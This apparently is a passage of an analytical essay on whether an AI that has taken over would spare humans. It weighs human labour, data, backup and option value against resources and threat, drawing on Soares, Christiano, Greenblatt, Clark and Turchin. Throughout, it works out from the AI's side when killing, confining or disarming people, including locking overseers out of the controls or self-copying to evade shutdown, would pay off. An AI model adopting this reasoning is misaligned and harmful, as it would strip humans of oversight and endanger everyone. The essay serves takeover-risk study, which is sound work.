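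It is hard to know how much the proof depended on Alpöge's guidance. In August, Anthropic had described an earlier result about the zeta function as an unintended by-product of asking Claude to resolve the hypothesis, which it couldn't do at the time. Claude succeeded in November with Alpöge guiding it, but by then Anthropic had also released a stronger model. Alpöge supplied judgement about where to look, not new facts about human life that only a living person could provide. That judgement is skilled labour, which an AI would stop needing once it could judge as well as he does.

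The aftermath also counts against the essay's theory of compression. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. According to the essay, an agent that runs a simulation already has the pattern in its shortest form, so it can't learn anything by working further on it. But people and an AI found a far shorter form of something they already had, within days and without new observations of the world.

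However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that AI models might solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be checked like a proof, because whether the wedding went well depends on what the guests thought of it, and somebody has to ask them.

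### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

In much of science, ideas can be checked by experiment, but each experiment takes time, so a researcher has to choose which ones to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

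The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, so it typically reached the same result in less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The result is good evidence that an AI can decide what to try next without an expert's help, at least when the goal is clear and results come quickly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. It found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this is only weak evidence that AI needs people for new ideas. With at most 40 hours of computing time on one chip, combining known methods was probably the sensible strategy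 for both humans and AI.

The models did worse when the goal was less clearly defined. On four of the tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring rule and told the models only that a score existed. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had known the rule. Opus 5.0 responded by building its own tests, often using public datasets chosen as likely to resemble the hidden one, so stored human records took the place of the missing human guidance.

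*TasteVal* doesn't measure how well AI chooses problems, and the evidence on that is less favourable to AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Judging questions is also difficult. Anthropic's test of judgement about AI safety research mainly measured agreement with experienced researchers, and Anthropic estimated that human researchers agree with the test's own answers only 77% of the time.

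At present, then, people are the standard for judging which questions are worth asking. An AI with its own goals wouldn't necessarily need them for that. A paperclip maximiser could judge a question by whether the answer leads to more paperclips, which it can count by itself. An AI that wanted to ask questions people find interesting would have more reason to keep consulting people, because their interests change.

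*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models keep up with such changes. It gave six models archives of research literature that stopped at 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches, so within a year the archives had become a poor guide to the specific work people were doing. The comparison is a weaker test of whether an AI can do science alone, because a proposal can be excellent without matching anything that people published.

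### What only living people can supply

"Data" here refers to three things an AI might need: information that makes it more capable, information that keeps a goal about human affairs up to date, and records of what people have already done.

To become more capable, an AI needs a way to find out when it is wrong. A computer program is enough for problems whose answers it can check, while questions about nature require instruments and access to the physical world. Studying living humans would make the AI better at dealing with them, but it would have little use for that skill after they were gone. Some human pattern might turn out to be useful for another purpose, such as fighting a rival AI. The next section discusses such unknown future uses as a reason for keeping humans as a backup.

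Stored records can be enormously valuable to an AI without giving it a reason to spare the people who made them. If it killed people, it would keep the existing records and lose only what they would have added. Suppose people add 3% a year to the stock of human writing, and an AI makes 5% fewer mistakes each time the stock doubles. Doubling takes about 23 years, so if the AI killed everyone today, in 23 years it would be making about 5% more mistakes than if it had spared them. Avoiding such a small, distant loss could easily be worth less to the AI than the resources people use.

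Records have gaps, such as the unwritten knowledge of chip engineers. These gaps give an AI a reason to delay killing people until the missing knowledge has been recorded, which it could do by interviewing the engineers and filming them at work. It could also first run every experiment on people that it expected to need.

Keeping a goal up to date does require living people, but only because the goal already concerns them. For example, an AI that wants everyone in a city to enjoy their dinner needs to know what they like, and last year's records won't do because tastes change. If it killed them, it would no longer need the information, but it would also have nobody to feed. It spares them because it wants them to enjoy dinner, which is part of V, the final value it places on humans, and its need for data gives it no further reason to spare them.

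A slightly different goal would remove even this protection. An AI that wants to predict tomorrow's human behaviour as accurately as possible could kill everyone and then correctly predict that nobody will do anything. An AI that wants to keep discovering new things about living humans couldn't achieve its goal this way, and it is the clearest case of an agent that needs people purely for information.

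Even that agent might not need many people. A random sample of a thousand is enough to estimate how common an opinion is to within about three percentage points, whether the whole population is a million or eight billion. Finding rare patterns takes more people, for the same reason that small collections of text often lack rare words. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person with a trait that occurs once in a million, the AI would need to sample about three million people, which is only about one in every 2,700 alive today.

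## Reliability and option-value arguments for keeping humans as a backup

An AI that no longer needed human labour or new human information might still want to keep people in reserve. They could restart it after a breakdown, or they might prove useful in a way it hadn't foreseen. Reliability engineers have studied when a spare system is worth having, and economists have studied when it is better to keep something of uncertain value than to destroy it.

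### When a second system helps

Suppose a hospital has two generators, each with a 1% chance of failing in a storm. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one storm out of 10,000. But if both are in the same basement, a flood will stop them together, so the second generator won't protect the hospital against flooding.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, engineers have never agreed on one definition, but most describe two or more components that fail at about the same time as the direct result of a shared cause. The slides divide the shared cause into a root cause, such as the flood, and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it, such as the basement. Components can also share a design, software or a maintenance crew.

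The most common way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of two components fails with probability p, then roughly

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The squared term is the chance that both fail by coincidence, and βp is the chance that one cause stops both. With p at 1% and β at 5%, both fail about 0.059% of the time. That is almost six times the rate for independent failures, and shared causes account for about 85% of it.

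In this model, a common cause stops every component, so adding more generators to the basement would not change βp. Similarly, a million identical copies of an AI would protect it well against a fire in one building but not against a fault in the code they all run. Engineers reduce βp by separating the components or building them differently from one another.

Real values of β are small but not negligible. A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives 0.5% to 5% for the computers in safety equipment, and 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used records from American nuclear power plants for 2006 to 2020 and found that when one of a pair of motor-driven pumps failed, the other failed from the same cause about 1.1% of the time. The figure was 3.5% when the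 cause was environmental, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

Ma and colleagues also report that common-cause failures of all kinds at these plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. If engineers achieved this by finding and removing shared causes, an AI could presumably do the same for its own machines, and would then need people less. But nobody has ever seen an AI civilisation fail, so the AI would have no such records to work from, and any value of β for its civilisation would be a guess.

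### What could stop both humans and machines

Humans look like an ideal backup because they have little in common with computers. The table compares how some possible disasters would affect each.

| Disaster | AI and its machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in software that every copy runs | Could stop all of them | No direct harm |
| Severe solar storm | Damages power grids and satellites | No injuries, but cities lose power |
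| Pandemic | No direct harm | Could kill most people |
| Nuclear war | Destroys power stations and factories | Kills many at once and more by famine |
| Large asteroid impact | Destroys equipment and darkens solar panels | Destroys cities and darkens crops |

The solar storm shows how two very different systems can come to fail together. It would not harm human bodies, but most people now rely on electric pumps, refrigerators and factories for food and water. If an AI ran all this equipment, a software fault that stopped the AI would also leave people hungry. People who could feed and govern themselves without the AI would therefore be a better backup than people it looked after.

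Survivors would also need to know how to make the repair. Rausand and Lundteigen's own version of the formula applies to equipment that engineers test at regular intervals. The chance of failure is higher when the intervals are longer, because a spare can break without anyone noticing. If machines had made every chip for two centuries, the AI might not discover that people had forgotten how to make chips until it needed them to. It could prevent this by having people practise, but people who know how to rebuild an AI's industry would also be better able to build a rival AI.

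### The backup calculation

Suppose an AI civilisation has a 1% chance per century of a failure it can't repair, and humans could restore it in a tenth of those cases. Keeping humans then raises its chance of surviving each century by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but humans could plausibly restore it a tenth of the time if they survived the failure in half of cases, had the necessary skills in 40% of those, and chose to help half of the time when they had the skills.

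Lowering the risk of destruction by a tenth of a percentage point per century is worth more to an AI that plans far ahead. If the risk is 1% per century, the AI's chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. If human help lowers the risk to 0.9%, the chance rises to 40.5%. For an AI with plans for a million years, that reduction might be worth far more than the land people live on.

But people might also attack the AI or switch it off. If their presence adds more than 0.1 percentage points of risk per century, they make the AI less likely to survive on balance. If it adds 0.2 points, for example, the total risk with humans is 1.1% per century, and the AI's chance of lasting 10,000 years falls to 33.1%.

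Becoming stronger doesn't determine which side of this line an AI is on, because both the threat T and the backup B in the elimination inequality shrink as the AI becomes more secure. An AI that runs on a single power grid has a lot to fear from people but is also quite likely to need rescuing, while one with independent factories on several planets has little to fear and would seldom need help. Humans are worth keeping as a backup only if T shrinks faster than B.

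The value of humans as a backup also depends on the AI's other backups. If those could repair nine-tenths of the failures, only 0.1% per century would be left for humans, and repairing a tenth of those would add just 0.01 percentage points. However, the remaining failures would probably include many faults common to all the machines, for which a different kind of system is most useful. If humans could repair half of the remaining failures, they would add 0.05 points.

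### Irreversible acts and later information

The backup calculation assumes that the AI knows what it might need humans for. If it doesn't, that uncertainty may give it another reason to keep them.

Two economics papers from 1974 made this idea precise. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide whether to develop a wilderness if it can't reverse the development and may later learn more about what the wilderness was worth. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both papers, keeping the land has extra value even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible act.

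For example, suppose an AI would gain 5 units of value by killing everyone now. There is a 10% chance that it will one day find a use for humans worth 40 units, and otherwise they will be worth nothing to it. On average they are worth 4 units, so an AI that had to decide once and for all would kill them.

Now let the AI wait until it knows whether humans have a use. Waiting costs it 1 unit, because it gets their resources later. If it finds a use, it keeps them and has 40 units. If not, it kills them and has 4. On average it gets

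0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6

which is better than the 5 units from killing them now. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible acts too often, and an AI that simply compared 4 with 5 would make the same mistake.

Traeger's (2014) *On option values in environmental and resource economics* separates the value of learning if the forest is preserved from the net value of preserving it. An AI that waited but learned nothing would have 4 units, so learning is worth 3.6. Subtracting the 1 unit lost by waiting gives a net value of 2.6 for sparing people for now.

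These results apply most directly to all-or-nothing choices, and their conclusion may not hold when a decision-maker can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more often than economists had recognised, but fails for decision-makers who strongly resist having less at one time in exchange for more at another. Extinction is all or nothing, but an AI could choose how many people to spare. It could kill nearly everyone and still keep the option of using humans later, since the survivors could have children.

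### Letters to a future AI

Several writers have made these arguments in open letters to future AIs. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, writes mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but isn't yet a superintelligence. Chakrabarti (2025) updated a 2023 appeal to superintelligence by James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller. The letters also discuss simulated worlds and possible bargains with aliens, but both give practical reasons for keeping humans that don't depend on those ideas.

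Turchin argues that an AI that spares humanity keeps the option of killing it later, while killing it is irreversible. As the AI learns more about the world, it may find a use for humans that is not obvious to it now. He advises it to postpone irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself or has a complete model of the universe. Chakrabarti adds that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now. The AI might be able to bring humanity back, but this could take more resources than preserving it, and the people it brought back would be less inclined to trust the AI.

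Turchin (2017) posted a summary of an earlier version online, and commenters objected that an AI would discount arguments from someone so eager to stay alive. He replied that a strong motive might also help him find powerful arguments. The objection matters less for arguments about backups and delay, since an AI could check the calculations itself without trusting whoever suggested them.

A more serious problem is that option value gives an AI a reason to wait only until it has learned enough. In the numerical example, the AI still kills everyone nine times out of ten, just a little later. A commenter on the 2023 appeal, playing the part of an AI that cares nothing for people, said it would probably keep some humans while it was unsure of their use. But it expected to work out its best strategy eventually, so its uncertainty would not protect them for long. Chakrabarti asks for little more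 than this in the letter, only a deferral of perhaps hundreds of years.

Waiting is also riskier for the AI than Turchin's asymmetry implies. The OECD notes that the costs on both sides of a decision can be irreversible. An AI can kill people later only if they haven't destroyed it first. In the example, suppose there is a 3% chance that people destroy the AI while it waits, and that it would lose 100 units if they did. Its expected loss is 3 units, more than the 2.6 it gains by waiting.

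Turchin answers that people will be useful to an AI for as long as they are dangerous to it. While it runs in data centres, people can switch it off, but it also needs them to generate its electricity. Once it becomes a cloud of microscopic machines somewhere in the ocean, he writes, even nuclear weapons couldn't destroy it. He thinks the period in between, when people could still hurt it but it could survive without them, will be very short and may not exist. An AI that killed everyone for safety would therefore either lose the electricity it runs on or eliminate people who could no longer harm it.

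Turchin's argument depends on the AI going almost directly from human-run data centres to microscopic machines. If it relied on ordinary robots and factories instead, it might spend years or decades able to survive without humans but still within range of their missiles. Its safety motive for killing people would be strongest during those years, and Turchin's argument would not apply.

A critic on the same forum objects that the 2023 appeal gives no figures to show that recreating humanity would take more resources than feeding billions of people in the meantime. The critic accepts some of the reasons for keeping humans, but not for keeping so many. Conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand of them, not a billion, and the critic argues that an AI could likewise get most of the benefits from a few thousand people in a space habitat, where it could sedate them or shut off their life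 support if they rebelled. The critic considers billions of free people too dangerous because they would never stop looking for a way to regain control.

Turchin's own estimates make this plan look attractive. He allows ten tons of habitat per person, so a space station for all of humanity would take less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system, a far smaller fraction than even 0.1 percentage points of survival probability. But he also estimates that a base for a small group would weigh several thousand tons or less, and that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store the information about humans. An AI persuaded to keep humanity because doing so takes so few resources might notice that storing the information would take even fewer.

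### Cheaper backups

The critic's space habitat would preserve option value, which requires only that the AI be able to have humans again when it wants them. But it would be a very poor backup. If the AI controls the air supply, the same failure that leaves it needing human help may also suffocate the humans. To serve as a backup when the AI fails, humans must already be alive and able to manage by themselves.

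Stored genomes show the difference between the reliability and option-value arguments most clearly. Turchin suggests that an AI could keep DNA and historical records for billions of years and bring people back if it needed them. He advises an AI that must kill humanity to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or scanning them. If this worked, killing everyone would be reversible, and the option-value argument would protect people only to the extent that storage was unreliable or revival took a lot of resources. But a genome can't repair a power station, so something would have to grow the children and raise them for twenty years. If the AI could still do that, it probably wouldn't need rescuing.

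Distant copies of the AI protect it against local disasters. A copy on Mars would survive an asteroid impact on Earth and could rebuild what the impact destroyed. But it would not survive a fault it shared with the original, and a bad software update might reach both planets on the same day. The AI could reduce this danger by keeping old versions switched off and out of contact, but they would still contain any fault present from the beginning.

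**Varied AI designs** are the best substitute, because they can protect against faults in the original design. Engineers use this approach, but Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because varied equipment is more complicated and leads to maintenance mistakes. An AI would also have to worry that a different design might have different goals, since a backup clever enough to rebuild a civilisation would be clever enough to take it over. The backup could perhaps be simple instead, like the watchdog timer in many computers, a small circuit that restarts the machine if it stops responding. Because the circuit can't do anything else, it couldn't take over, but it also couldn't repair a broken factory.

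Turchin argues that people have an advantage over any new design because human intelligence has proved stable over the course of evolution. Humans have lasted for roughly 300,000 years without outside repair, which no machine has done. An AI couldn't be sure that a new design had no hidden fault until the design had run for a very long time. However, the human record is mostly of gathering food and raising children, and people have made computer chips for less than a century.

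A small, independent population would keep much of this advantage and use fewer resources. The number of people needed depends on what they would have to do to restore the AI. If the AI left a sealed copy of itself with a power supply and clear instructions, a village might be enough. Rebuilding the chip industry would take many more people, since Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions. An AI could reduce the number by storing spare chips and machines, as long as these lasted until somebody needed them.

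Chakrabarti's reason to prefer a large population is that a few people among billions may produce ideas far outside the usual range, while the rest maintain the civilisation that makes those ideas possible. An AI might therefore want to keep human thinking as a complement to its own. This is a better argument for keeping millions of people than for keeping all eight billion, because each additional million is less likely to contribute something new. A larger population might also be more dangerous to the AI.

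Keeping several small populations would be safer than keeping one, because disease could wipe out a single village. Isolating them from each other would help prevent an epidemic from reaching them all and make it harder for them to join forces against the AI. This might require fewer resources than any other backup that still used living humans, but it would not include most of the people alive today.

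### Which AI the rescuers would restart

Even humans who could restart the AI might not restart the same one. Turchin writes that if people switch an AI off, they will probably start it again "with some corrections". He means this as reassurance, because a flawed successor built by the AI might never give anyone the chance to try again. But an AI that wants paperclips would gain nothing from being restarted if the corrections made it want something else.

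In the backup calculation, humans restored the civilisation in a tenth of the cases. If they kept its goals in only a fifth of those, they would raise the chance that its goals survive by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.1. The benefit could even be negative, because an AI with corrected goals might take apart the paperclips that the original had already made, whereas a dead civilisation would not.

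Turchin argues that an AI should welcome corrections because it may be working from a mistaken version of its goals, and its creators know the right version. If it kills them, it will never find out what it was supposed to do. This would persuade an AI that wants to do what its creators intended and is unsure what that is, but not an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which could learn that its makers had wanted only one paperclip and still want to make as many as possible, because it values paperclips rather than its makers' intentions.

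The prospect of human rescue is much more valuable to an AI with human-derived goals than to a paperclip maximiser. If people lost the paperclip maximiser's code, they would be very unlikely to build another AI with the same goal. But if an AI had learned from human books to value music, scientific discovery and friendship, people might train its replacement on the same books. Even if they never built another AI, they would go on writing music and making discoveries, so some of what the AI valued would continue. Being restored exactly would therefore matter less to an AI the more closely its goals resembled people's.

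An AI that had learned mainly to seek influence or approval for itself would gain much less from this, even if its goals came from humans. Any AI that hoped for rescue would also have to consider how its rescuers would remember it. They might try hard to get it back if they had lived well alongside it, but they would have good reason to leave it switched off if it had confined them to villages for 500 years.

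## Estimates of what an AI would gain by killing humans

People's value to an AI as workers, sources of information or a backup protects them only if it exceeds what the AI would gain by killing them, which is R + T in the elimination inequality. For an AI that has already taken control and can expand into space, estimates of R are less than a billionth of everything it could ever obtain. T is harder to estimate, and in a conflict it can be enormous.

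### What an indifferent AI could take

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to people. He begins with the energy stored in living things, recalling from an old calculation he hadn't rechecked that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. An AI could use this energy to think or build faster, and its probes might then reach galaxies that the universe's expansion would otherwise have carried too far away.

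There is far more energy elsewhere than in the biosphere, but Soares argues that an AI can take both. As in the 2016 resource theorem, the AI only has to get more energy from the biosphere than it uses to collect it. It could also kill people without touching their bodies, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors.

The amounts are small by the standards of such an AI. If Soares's figure held for the whole planet, burning the biosphere would provide, just once, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than half a millisecond, since the Earth catches only about 4.5 ten-billionths of its light. The fuel would matter more to an AI still confined to the Earth and using only a small part of its sunlight.

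Yudkowsky uses the same fraction in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would give up 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight it could collect, which he compares to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand over the money without some reason to. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the Earth is safe just because the solar system is large, and he is right that this alone doesn't make it safe. But the comparison doesn't show what an AI would do if it had a faint reason to be generous.

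### The price of a month

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares's post that Soares should put numbers on the argument. He guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He thought an AI that spared people would mainly be delayed by having to keep the Earth livable, and he put that delay closer to a month than a year. He thought people who expect AI to develop as abruptly as Soares does should estimate the delay at hours or days.

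Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a civilisation starting from here could ever affect. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, a loss of three galaxies. A month's delay would therefore put about one part in 60 billion out of reach, or a quarter of a galaxy, which is well inside Christiano's range. Ord assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, these limits may not apply.

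A quarter of a galaxy is about 25 billion stars, so the delay matters far more to the AI than the Earth's share of sunlight, or even the whole Sun.

These fractions apply to a patient AI that wants distant galaxies. If an AI's goals concerned only the Earth, people would occupy a large part of what it wanted. Human-derived goals could easily be like this, since nearly everything people have ever wanted is on this planet.

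### How much care is enough

Christiano concluded that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against them would decide whether an AI did so. Humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on odd causes such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care about humans even a little.

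Soares granted that an AI might well care slightly about "something kinda like humans". He expected it to satisfy this preference by building an improved imitation of us, which he counted as killing us. He also thought that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

They disagree mainly about V, the final value placed on humans, and not much about R. The dispute resumed in the comments on Ryan Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover for Redwood Research. Greenblatt argued that extremely small amounts of motivation could be enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. A commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't lead an agent to spend a small share of its budget on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending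 1% of the grocery money on apples. Likewise, an AI that likes the Earth slightly less than a spare galaxy would choose the galaxy every time.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of care, in which an AI will give up a billionth of its resources however rich it turns out to be. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

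These kinds of care lead to very different behavior. Another commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star, and thought that it would slow its expansion to spare us. But eight billion people would be worth only as much to this AI as eight million stars, and at Ord's rate it loses that many in about 14 minutes, so it would not delay any longer than that. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each life at more than about three stars. If an AI instead set aside a billionth of whatever it owned for humanity, a month's delay would use up only a sixtieth of that share.

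Human-derived goals might include a third attitude that involves no budget. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI with messy values learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans, but it would avoid harming existing ones. If it treated this as a rule rather than weighing it against its other goals, the number of stars it could gain by killing humans wouldn't matter.

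An AI might care enough about humans to keep them alive without preserving the life we have now. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cares slightly might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. An AI that acts on faint preferences may also act on harmful ones, such as a preference for making the Earth more beautiful in a way that kills everyone on it.

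Greenblatt also expects that others might offer the AI something in exchange for keeping us alive. They could be aliens it meets later, or distant parties it can't communicate with but whose choices it can predict. Trading with such distant parties is called acausal trade. A critic answered that some of these trading partners might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living one.

### When people are a threat

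Soares's other argument is about T, specifically the danger that people will build a rival superintelligence. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to make sure they never build one.

Christiano disagreed in the case of an AI that is already very powerful. He wrote that it could reduce the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the thread suggested assigning several superintelligent police officers to every human, which would not take many resources compared with keeping the human alive.

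This doesn't make T negligible, because R is also very small. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance that people ruin all the AI's plans is worth sixty times as much to it as the month it would save by killing them. Christiano was talking about inconvenience rather than ruin, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, an AI might kill people for safety even if they were almost harmless and it would never kill them for their resources. Ord similarly calculates that our descendants should delay leaving for the stars by a year if this improves their chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

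Christiano thought that AIs were more likely to kill humanity for reasons that have little to do with indifference:

- **War between AIs.** If all AIs expand a few days sooner, they gain almost nothing between them. If one of them does, it may take a much larger share from the others. He considered this the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- **Weakness during a takeover.** An AI that isn't yet dominant might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also have no other way to be sure that people can't hurt it.
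- **Unfriendly preferences.** An AI might be impatient, dislike humans, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the cause of extinction that Christiano considers most likely becomes less likely, and the case for expecting deaths depends more on the AI's indifference and its fear of a rival.

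People also disagree about whether killing humans would help an AI take over. One of Greenblatt's critics in the Redwood Research discussion argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity has to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and that once there were enough robots, an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI gaining power step by step would only provoke a stronger response by killing large numbers of people. Others objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, or at least foreign customers, and an AI may want neither. This is a good objection if the AI has its own robots, but an AI that still needs human workers and allies is in much the same position as a coup leader.

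### Killing or disarming

Aaron Clark's paper *The Veto Variable* analyses the threat people pose to an AI without assuming anything about what the AI wants. As long as people can switch an AI off or change its goal, the AI should expect to achieve less. The loss, d, is the probability that they intervene multiplied by the damage if they do. Killing them would remove this loss, but the AI would also lose everything they supply, which Clark calls S. The AI therefore gains at most d − S, which is roughly T − D in the elimination inequality.

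For example, suppose an AI would achieve 100 units if nobody interfered, and there is a 10% chance of an intervention that reduces this by 60. Then d, the expected loss from intervention, is 6. If human work is worth 20 units to the AI, killing everyone leaves it 14 units worse off, even if the attempt uses no resources and is certain to succeed.

If robots take over the work, S falls to 1 and success would gain the AI 5 units. But Clark assumes that a failed attempt would almost certainly provoke people to intervene. If they then destroyed the AI, it would lose the 94 units it could expect by doing nothing. The AI would therefore need about a 95% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile.

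Killing everyone is also a very roundabout way to stop an intervention. Clark puts the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at around 20,000, or one person in 400,000. If the AI locked them out of the controls, it would lose almost none of the work that everyone else does and could gain nearly all of d. It could also persuade them to support it, make itself indispensable, or copy itself onto machines they don't control. In the example with robots, killing everyone is better for the AI than a lockout only if the people left alive would still pose a risk worth more than 1 unit.

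Clark says his argument doesn't determine which response an AI would choose. The argument supports disarming people much better than killing them. But disarming them wouldn't remove the threat that worries Soares, because people could build a rival AI without access to the first one's controls. To prevent that, the AI would also have to control the world's chip factories and laboratories, which is still far short of killing everybody.

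Clark also limits the argument to agents that see no benefit in being corrected. An AI that expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes has a reason to leave those overseers in place. If an AI's human-derived goal requires that people exist and do well, killing them would defeat the goal, but quietly taking away their power to intervene might not.

### Trade with someone who could rob you

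Trade looks like another reason to keep people alive. According to the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make the same amount of either. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

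| | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes its own | 26 | 50 |
| Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia gains because every hour it spends making hot dogs is an hour it can't spend making buns, which it is especially good at. By the same reasoning, an AI that outperformed people at every task could still gain by leaving some tasks to them.

The calculation compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that this comparison makes sense only if each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted the Portuguese to do whatever work they did best, but he would not have had to make them better off.

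The principle also leaves out the value of the land the workers use. Suppose a town produces goods worth $10 to an AI, using land and sunlight from which the AI could make goods worth $77. Trade can earn the AI at most $10, so it gains more by seizing the land. In the inequality, D is 10 and R is 77. Yudkowsky adds that it would be odd if people could make better use of sunlight than a superintelligence, by the superintelligence's own standards.

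People could lose out even if the AI never used force. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't specify how the two sides divide the gains, and *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* warns that it doesn't guarantee pay above any particular level. If an AI bid up the price of farmland until a day's food cost $2, a worker who could earn only $1 a day would starve despite gaining from every trade.

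An AI might try to seize human resources even with little chance of success. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes an AI so much more productive than its human trading partner that a one in 50,000 chance would be enough for it to try. In the example based on Clark's paper, the AI needed a 95% chance. The figures differ so much mainly because the AI in the second example would be destroyed if it failed. Trade can keep the peace with an AI that has something to lose by attacking, but people first need some other source of protection.

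### Break-even figures

The table shows how large D, B and V, taken together, must be for an AI to leave people alone. It expresses this as a share of everything the AI could ever achieve, assuming that sparing people delays the AI by a month.

| Situation | D + B + V must exceed |
|---|---|
| Patient AI, no rivals, people harmless | 1 part in 60 billion |
| The same, but with a one-in-a-billion chance that people ruin its plans | about 1 part in a billion |
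| Impatient AI that values results half as much for each year it has to wait | 5.6% |
| AI in a race where a month's delay cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 40% | 10% |

In the top row, almost any benefit from humans would give the AI enough reason to keep them alive. Their work would be enough if it brought the AI's expansion forward by more than a month. Their value as a backup would be enough if it raised the AI's chance of lasting by one part in 60 billion, and the invented figure in the last section, a tenth of a percentage point per century, is 60 million times larger. But the row assumes that people are harmless, and people capable enough to serve as a backup might not be.

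A race between AIs changes the estimate by a factor of six billion. If two AIs have equal industries that double in size every month, one that delays its growth by a month to spare humanity would then face a rival twice its size. It might care about people far more than Christiano thought necessary and still decide that sparing them would put it at too great a disadvantage. But D can also rise in a conflict. An AI with human engineers and soldiers on its side has a reason to keep them alive if they improve its chance of winning by more than the delay reduces it.

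These are the conditions for leaving everyone free, not for keeping a small captive group.

### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt has tried to combine these considerations into forecasts, all of which assume that AIs with aims opposed to their developers' have already taken over. In the thread under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that the AIs would kill more than 99% of people and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone. He later revised this to a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance of billions of deaths.

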